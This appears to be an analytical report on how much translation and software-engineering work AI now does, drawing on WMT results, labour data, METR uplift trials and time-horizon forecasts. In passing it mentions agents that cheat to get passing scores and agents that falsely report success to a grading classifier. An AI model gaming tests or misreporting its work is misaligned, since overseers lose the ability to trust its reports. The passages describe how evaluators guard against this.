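| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
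| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

Different people scored different languages, so the gap between the AI and human scores within a language pair is more informative than the scores themselves. On the penalty scale, AI tied with the human translator from English to Korean and scored worse from Japanese to Chinese. Overall, at least one AI system matched or beat the professional translator in 10 of the 15 language pairs.

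The human translations were not the best that people can do. Professionals wrote them, but Kocmi and colleagues note that the translations may contain errors and did not necessarily go through the editing that a sworn translation or a published novel would. A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the annotators had also made mistakes, overlooking nonexistent words and marking correct passages as wrong. In the researcher's own marking, the best AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored clearly higher than the human translator.

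These results mean that the 2016 forecast came true. The survey named Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages, and by 2025 AI was ahead of professionals in Czech and Chinese and 1.5 points behind them in a dialect of Arabic. The forecast only required AI to match untrained bilinguals, which would presumably have been easier. AI therefore probably reached the milestone by 2024, and perhaps some years earlier, but finding the exact year would require comparing it with untrained bilinguals. Even the bolder version of the forecast, that AI would match professionals, was only about a year early for most of the language pairs WMT tested.

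The forecasters did well here, but this is one question with 42 respondents, and the result depended on a generous definition. If the question had required AI to match professionals on nearly all texts in nearly all languages, 2024 would have been too early.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues report in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) that standard translation tests are close to saturation, so they can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. Annotators in the 2026 competition marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and labelled 49.1% of them major, according to figures that Kanojia, Lo and colleagues compiled for *In the Blind* (2026). That total includes errors by weak systems, so it is a poor guide to how often the best ones make major errors.

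### Where AI still falls short

The type of text matters less than one might expect, at least on WMT's scores. In the seven pairs from English where an AI system came first, excluding Maasai, the winning systems averaged about 96 on fiction, 90 on news, 90 on social media posts and 84 on speech. Speech was probably hardest because many systems worked from automatic transcripts, which contained errors.

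The high score for fiction is misleading. The English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and Kocmi and colleagues did not select it for difficulty as they did the news and speech. They add that when translations are scored by marking errors, one with no mistakes can score high even if it loses the author's voice. The researcher who rechecked the Serbian texts tried to measure this by also marking passages that read exceptionally naturally. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a middling system, had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. These scores don't show whether a publisher could use any of these translations for a serious novel.

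Languages with little written material are still difficult for AI, but not equally so. In Maasai, AI scored slightly higher than the human translator, but both scored below 10 out of 100, and some systems wrote Swahili instead. The annotators also barely agreed with each other, so the result is almost no evidence of how AI compares with a competent Maasai translator. In Bhojpuri, however, AI scored 94.9, possibly because the language has tens of millions of speakers and is closely related to Hindi. Icelandic and Estonian are well documented for their size, yet professional translators still outscored AI in both.

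Specialist vocabulary is another weakness. In a 2026 competition on translating scientific texts from English to Turkish, models fell well behind human experts at following expert terminology, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026). The organisers of WMT's own terminology competition seem to have found the source of the difficulty. They titled their 2026 paper "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

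The same pattern appears in the *Last Translation Benchmark*, which is meant to be much harder. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 short passages in 109 languages from people who had found that AI translated them badly. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has separate words for male and female nurses, and the leading models chose the female one. Each passage comes with rules for a correct translation, and a translation passes only if it satisfies all of them. Translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, passed about 42% of the time, and human translations passed about 99% of the time.

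That gap exaggerates AI's weakness on ordinary text, because contributors could submit a passage only if at least eight of ten AI translations failed and their own passed. But the benchmark helps show why models fail. When Zouhar and colleagues showed a group of models the rules in advance, the models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, compared with only 13.0% when the models had to write the rules themselves. The models could usually produce the right translation once somebody pointed out the difficulty, but they rarely identified it on their own.

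Human readers often didn't notice the errors either. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual people to rate a sample of the translations before and after seeing the rules. They first gave the human versions 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0, and afterwards 90.8 and 68.1. Some raters may have thought the rules important only because they had just read them. But if many had missed the errors, a customer who can't read the other language has little chance of finding them, which is a particular problem for contracts and medical instructions.

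### What happened to translators

Machine translation began to affect translators' work long before it matched professionals. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010. They found that translator employment did worse where more people used the app, and they got the same result with a statistical method meant to rule out a common cause. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell.

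This comparison doesn't show that the total number of translators was falling, because employment can grow everywhere and still grow more slowly in the places that use the app most. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* says this happened in the earlier period. But it also reports that the number of American translators has dropped markedly in the last five years, and that their share of all US employment is down almost 20% from its peak. Their typical wages have also fallen behind those in the wider economy.

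These figures are hard to reconcile with Narayanan's statement that translator employment has stayed roughly stable, unless he meant a longer period or different countries. Translators are difficult to count because the occupation is small, so general surveys reach few of them, and payroll figures leave out the many who freelance. Employment statistics can also miss much of the fall in freelance demand, because a freelancer who loses half her work still counts as a translator.

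Surveys of translators suggest something similar but are weaker evidence. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work have more reason to answer the survey, so the true shares may be lower.

Many agencies now have AI write the first draft and pay a translator to correct it, usually at a lower rate per word. The industry calls this post-editing. Some evidence suggests that it produces better translations than working from scratch. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used an automatic metric to rank the entries in the 2026 competition. Post-edited translations came first or second in every language pair that included them. Translations that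 people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 and never came higher than eighth.

This ranking needs confirmation from human raters, because systems can do well on automatic metrics without impressing people, and this metric may favour text that began as machine output. If the ranking is right, translators in 2026 still improve on AI output, even though AI does better than many of them working alone. An agency would then have good reason to keep employing translators, but to have them revise AI drafts instead of writing their own.

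### Does translation pass the 90% test?

Routine translation includes news, correspondence, product descriptions and similar texts in widely used languages. AI passes on quality for most of these languages, with exceptions such as Japanese, because the best systems match or beat ordinary professional work. This is the best supported of the verdicts here, based on thousands of human judgments. AI also passes easily on cost. Zouhar and colleagues paid an average of 20 cents to translate a thousand passages of about 20 words each, or roughly a dollar per 100,000 words.

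Whether AI does 90% of the work depends on how much checking the customer wants. Many customers want none, and for them AI already does the whole translation. Others pay for post-editing, in which a translator corrects the AI's output. If a translator who used to write 500 words an hour can correct 1,000, AI saves half of her time. For AI to save 90%, she would have to correct 5,000 words an hour, which is not much slower than reading both texts.

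That calculation may be too strict, because agencies check human translations as well. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second person to revise each translation. The criterion for the accounting clerk subtracted only supervision beyond the normal amount. If one person revises the AI's draft as they would a human's, the agency spends no extra time and the AI has done all of the first translator's work. So AI probably meets the criterion for translators who only write first drafts of routine texts, but not for those who also revise other people's work, deal with clients and maintain lists of approved terms. None of the studies above shows how translators divide their hours between these tasks, so they don't settle how many translators are in each group. They also don't compare how often AI and professionals make errors that cost the customer money,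 a comparison the criterion requires.

AI's results in specialist translation vary by field. It fails on scientific terminology, based on one competition in one language pair. Among languages with few written examples, it seems to pass in Bhojpuri and fail in Icelandic, and the Maasai data are too poor to judge. For literary translation, the evidence covers only a small amount of fiction, scored by a method that largely ignores style, so any claim of a pass or a fail is mostly a guess.

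The evidence is thinnest for legal and certified translation, since none of these studies compares AI with legal or sworn translators. Certified work also requires a named person to take responsibility for the translation, however good it is, before a court or registry will accept it. An AI system cannot do that under present rules. A forecast should therefore specify whether AI has to match the quality of a sworn translator's work or produce a translation that a court will accept. When courts will accept AI translations depends on legislators as well as AI developers.

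## Measuring how much of software work AI does now

Software work leaves better records than translation does. Companies log who or what wrote each line of code, when it went into use and what broke afterwards, and researchers have run experiments on programmers working with and without AI. The four main measures of AI's part in the work are the share of code it writes, the share of assigned tasks it completes unaided, how much faster engineers work with it, and whether it can deliver a whole project.

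Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell coding agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its agent, Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. AI therefore probably does noticeably less of the typical software team's work than these figures indicate.

### The share of code that AI writes

As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the new code merged into the company's shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its agent Claude Code in February 2025.

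The percentage depends on which lines are counted. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not credited to Claude include some that ordinary software generated. The choice of lines also mattered in 2025, when Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of merged code on only a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was around 50%.

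AI's share of a firm's code can also rise while its engineers write as much as before, or more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. Anthropic's engineers probably don't type that much, because the 20% includes other things, and one employee had written no code for about five months.

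Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of software work before AI, so an AI that writes 90% of a team's code may still be far from doing 90% of the job. Counting lines also gives every line equal weight, so a thousand lines of routine tests count for more than a ten-line fix that took someone a week to find.

Another Anthropic measure comes closer to the share of the job that AI does. It weights the company's AI research and development tasks by human working time and counts the ones that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of the task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is less than a third of the share of merged code Claude was writing in May, which was over 80%. The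 26% relies partly on Claude's own ratings and covers research as well as engineering, but it is based on hours, as the 90% test should be.

Outside the AI companies, the shares are lower and harder to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in February that Claude Code made about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software. That figure excludes other companies' agents and is already out of date. GitHub received about a billion commits in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. If people were still making a billion a year, agents and other automated tools would now account for more than nine-tenths of commits without people programming any less.

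### Tasks completed without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from OpenAI's researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

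The rate also varied between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. An average over all tasks would hide this difference and would change whenever researchers assigned more of one kind of work.

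OpenAI described its grading method in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures use an updated method, but any method of this kind has two weaknesses. The classifier may mark a failed task as a success because the agent wrongly reported success, and the excluded tasks are probably those where AI does worst, since developers find it hard to train models on work they can't check.

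Agents can complete some tasks with human help that they don't complete alone. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so their total success rate was more than twice their unaided rate. Udinmwen (2026) missed this distinction in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar article whose summary said that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". The agents may have completed some of those tasks after a single hint.

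The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from choosing tasks that suit the agents better rather than from better agents. Conversely, if researchers give better agents harder problems, the success rate could stay flat while the agents take over more of the work. The success rate also covers only delegated tasks. If researchers delegate half of their tasks, an agent that finishes 46% of those does just under a quarter of all the tasks.

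Anthropic publishes a similar measure for Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Here too, Claude judges the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The figure is much higher than OpenAI's, but the two companies' tasks and judges differ, so the gap is poor evidence that Claude is the better agent.

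Neither company had people attempt the same tasks. Engineers also get stuck, ask colleagues for help and abandon tasks, so an agent that completes 79% of its monitoring tasks alone might be better or worse at them than the median engineer. Because the 90% test depends on that comparison, these success rates can show that AI is improving rapidly but not whether it passes.

### How much faster engineers work

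Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, and the most careful way to measure it is a randomised trial. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do in their own projects. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers recorded how long each task took, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

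That result applies to the tools of early 2025, before most of these developers used agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The table converts the times into uplift, where a figure below 1x means AI slowed people down.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
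| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | 1.2x | 0.92x to 1.6x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.2x |

Both later intervals include 1x, which would mean no effect. But METR thinks the second trial underestimates the uplift because of who took part and which tasks they brought. A growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The first trial paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate also put people off. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

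Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes her 1.1 times as fast on seven of them and five times as fast on the other three. It cuts her total from 100 hours to about 70, an overall speedup of 1.4x. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures 1.1x.

Agents also make it hard to count hours, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily tell how long the first task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so the finished work differed between conditions. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

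In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids the problem of missing tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

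This is the gain from one AI model over another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. But making a script faster suits AI unusually well, because the computer measures every attempt within minutes. Anthropic gives each new model a similar exercise with no human help. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. AI is therefore likely to speed up engineers much more on such a task than it does on average across their week.

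#### Why people report larger gains than trials find

Surveys give much higher figures than METR's trials. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the figure from the company's surveys had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI of early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

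People are poor judges of the time they save. In METR's first trial, developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. They could see the code appear at once, and may have given less weight to the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes. Anthropic cites METR's research and expects the true uplift among its staff to be somewhat lower than 4x. Lifland and colleagues also think the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but add that the increase over the seven months is still informative unless the bias grew too. Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift in August 2026 was 2x.

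The surveys and trials also covered different people and tools. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own projects, where they already knew the code and had less to gain from an assistant. Anthropic's staff used a newer model, which was not yet public for part of that spring, and worked at a company organised around using it. Both results could be correct for the people they covered.

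Another reason is that "how much faster" has several meanings. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week writing features and 20 hours debugging, and AI makes her four times as fast at features but no faster at debugging. Her old week's work now takes 25 hours, an uplift of 1.6x. If she keeps spending 20 hours on each, she produces four times as many features, and her new week's work would take 100 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5x. But she presumably built the most useful features first. If the extra features are worth half as much, the value of her work rises to 1.75 times what it was.

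All three figures are correct for the same engineer in the same week. METR's trials come closest to measuring the first, though the developers chose their tasks with AI in mind. Anthropic's poll also tried to measure it, by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but someone answering quickly might think of everything they produced that month. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it without AI, so counting those years as time saved greatly exaggerates the gain.

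The true uplift for heavy users in late 2026 is probably around 2x, with a wide range on either side. Thomas Kwa reached a similar figure by a different method in a July post in METR's *Notes*. He started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and argued that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone give the company's researchers an uplift above 2x. His argument depends on the additional code being worth something, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

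Faster engineers don't speed up a company's product development by the same factor, because experiments also wait for computing capacity and decisions. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It judged that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

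### Whole projects

Judging finished projects avoids some of these problems, because the test is whether the software works. Two large projects from 2026 were rewrites, in which engineers replace a program with a new version that does the same things, usually in another programming language.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), he describes translating its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading that much code once at 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, would take over 1,000 hours. Eleven days contain only 264 hours, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automated checks.

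GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

The labour saved depends on what "backed by a team" means. Suppose the old way would have taken six people one to two years, or 6 to 12 person-years. The lead engineer spent about 0.3 years, so counting only that time, the project would be 20 to 40 times as efficient. If colleagues' reviewing, testing and advice added another person-year, the factor falls to between 5 and 9. Even a factor of 5 is far above anything in METR's trials, and the AI cost less than employing an experienced American engineer for a year.

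Rewrites suit AI because the old program completely specifies what the new one should do, including in all the odd cases that nobody wrote down. An agent can give both versions the same input, compare the outputs, and correct the new one until they match, without asking anybody. Many agents can also work at once because the old program is already divided into parts. Few projects have all these advantages. A team building a new product has nothing to compare it with, and may learn only after launch that customers wanted something else.

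Two successes also aren't enough to tell how often such projects fail, and companies rarely write up the rewrites they abandon. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had an interest in publicising a good result. It will take longer to find out whether engineers can maintain half a million lines that no person has read. But there is other evidence that AI can finish large, well-specified projects. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

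### An engineer's job, part by part

None of the four measures covers a whole job, so applying the 90% test requires dividing the job into tasks, as with the accounting clerk. The hours in this table are invented, except for the third of the year spent writing and debugging code, which follows Narayanan. The last column compares AI with the median professional engineer.

| Part of the job | Hours a year | Does AI match most engineers? |
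|---|---|---|
| Specifying what to build | 400 | No |
| Writing and debugging new code | 530 | Yes, for most well-specified work |
| Reviewing other people's code | 220 | Unproven |
| Deploying and running it | 150 | Partly |
| Maintaining old code | 300 | For most bugs |
| **Total** | 1,600 | |

**Specifying** software requires an engineer to work out what users need, choose which problem to tackle first and decide what to leave out. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, and OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task much like specifying software, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

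Anthropic has some evidence of improvement in smaller decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn during an investigation, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would do better than the researchers overall only if they took a wrong turn at more than two-thirds of their decisions.

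There is strong evidence that AI passes the 90% test for writing code. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, and Anthropic's engineers are presumably better than the median. But METR found in March 2026 that passing tests is a lower standard than writing code a colleague would accept. It studied AI-written fixes from SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes real bugs in open-source projects, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. The two findings are compatible because the agents METR studied worked without feedback, whereas an engineer at Anthropic can ask Claude to try again.

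Code for serving models is an exception, since OpenAI's agents complete only a quarter of these tasks on their own. This code has to run fast on many machines, and some faults probably appear only under heavy use, which makes it harder to check than most code. Other specialised fields may have similar problems.

**Reviewing.** An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. That makes it a valuable addition to human review, but it doesn't show that Claude reviews better than people do, because the analysis covers only bugs that human engineers missed and leaves out those that people catch and Claude would miss. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows, so its engineers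 evidently don't yet trust Claude's review enough to stop doing their own.

**Deploying.** Releasing software and keeping it running involves a lot of monitoring, and agents do most of it, judging by the 79% figure for monitoring training runs. They can also respond very quickly when something breaks. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. A person usually still decides whether to release. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

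In **maintenance**, AI probably matches most engineers at fixing reproducible bugs, because an engineer can check that the bug is gone. The 800 fixes at Anthropic were of this kind. Maintenance also involves deciding which old features to drop and keeping the design simple enough for the next change. A bad decision about these may cause no trouble for years, and AI hasn't been maintaining software long enough for us to judge how well it makes them.

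If AI can do all of the writing, half of the deploying and two-thirds of the maintaining, it can do 805 hours of work, or about half the job. If engineers spend a fifth of the time saved on instructing the AI and checking its work, the share falls to 40%. This engineer's job is well short of the 90% test, even though AI might write nearly all of her code. Even if AI did everything except specifying, the share would be at most 75%.

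Other engineers divide their time very differently. New employees at Anthropic mostly carry out tasks that someone else has specified, so AI could take over much more of their year's work than of a senior engineer's. A contractor who is paid only to move old programs into a new language spends almost all their time writing code and testing it against a known answer. The Bun and GitHub rewrites suggest that AI may already pass the 90% test for that job.

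## Projecting when coding will be automated

To project a date, a forecaster needs a measure that researchers have repeated for several years, its growth rate, and the value at which coding would count as automated. The best candidate measures are time horizons and uplift. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has estimates for models going back to 2019, but nobody knows how long a horizon would amount to automating coding. It is clearer how much uplift would count as automation, but the data on uplift are much worse.

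### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals on each task. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 2, 4 and 16 hours, METR multiplies the times together and takes the cube root, which gives about 5 hours. The ordinary average would be 7.3 hours, because one slow person affects it more. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

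An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent got a passing score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, $p$, to the time $t$ that the task takes a person:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher $\alpha$, and the left side falls by $\beta$ each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% success the odds are four to one and the left side is $\ln 4$, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{(\ln 4)/\beta}$.

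OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, so $\beta$ is about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete 86% of 15-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, though people often think it means how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI is much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

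The human baseline is also less demanding than it may appear. METR's professionals have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If an engineer who knows the code works three times as fast, a 27-hour task takes her nine hours. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A long horizon is therefore evidence about writing and debugging well-specified code, which is only part of an engineer's job.

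### From 27 hours to a month and a year

METR's first paper on the method, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. Part of the difference from seven months came from the change in tasks, since the old set gave 165 days for the same period. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was still seven months.

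*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. The old and new tasks aren't strictly comparable, but 3.6 months is probably near the fast end of what the record supports.

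A seven-month doubling time now looks too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the pre-2026 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Models passed that figure more than a month before the year ended. The evidence isn't conclusive, because estimates for single models are very uncertain. Early in the year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

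If the current horizon is $H_0$, the target is $H$ and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

$$T = D \log_2\frac{H}{H_0}.$$

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. A 2,000-hour working year is 6.2 doublings away. The table shows the wait from November 2026 at the fastest and slowest of METR's main estimates. The 80% rows assume that the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, so today's 80% horizon would be about five hours.

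| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | 2.6 | 9 months (late 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One month, 80% | 5.1 | 18 months (mid-2028) | 36 months (late 2029) |
| One year, 50% | 6.2 | 22 months (late 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| One year, 80% | 8.7 | 31 months (mid-2029) | 61 months (late 2031) |

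Requiring 80% success therefore delays each date by 9 to 17 months. If the two horizons differ by a factor of 10 for today's models, the delay is 12 to 23 months. These figures assume that both horizons grow at the same rate, as they have on METR's tasks.

It is unclear which row, if any, corresponds to automated coding. Few engineers spend a year on one uninterrupted task, so a 2,000-hour horizon could be more than the job requires. But an AI with that horizon at 50% would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and it might do much worse on work that nobody else had specified. The AI Futures Project, which began by forecasting from time horizons, now considers this uncertainty a serious weakness of the method. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to their Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers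 than its coding AI.

Forecasters also disagree about whether growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The 2,000-hour horizon then arrives after 17 months instead of 22. The doubling times never add up to more than 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. An infinite horizon is conceivable because a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, and an AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a superexponential curve, but doubling times have shortened since then, so the question is open again.

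### How far to trust the trend

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Including the people who failed raises the horizons by 28–47%, because when some people never finish a task, the times of those who do understate its difficulty.

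These errors affect a forecast less than the choice of doubling rate does. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a date by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. Choosing one rate over the other moves the date for a year-long task by 21 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time itself. If they did, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, so recent models' estimated horizons would be too low and the true doubling time even shorter.

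METR also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian examined this by fitting a flexible curve to 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

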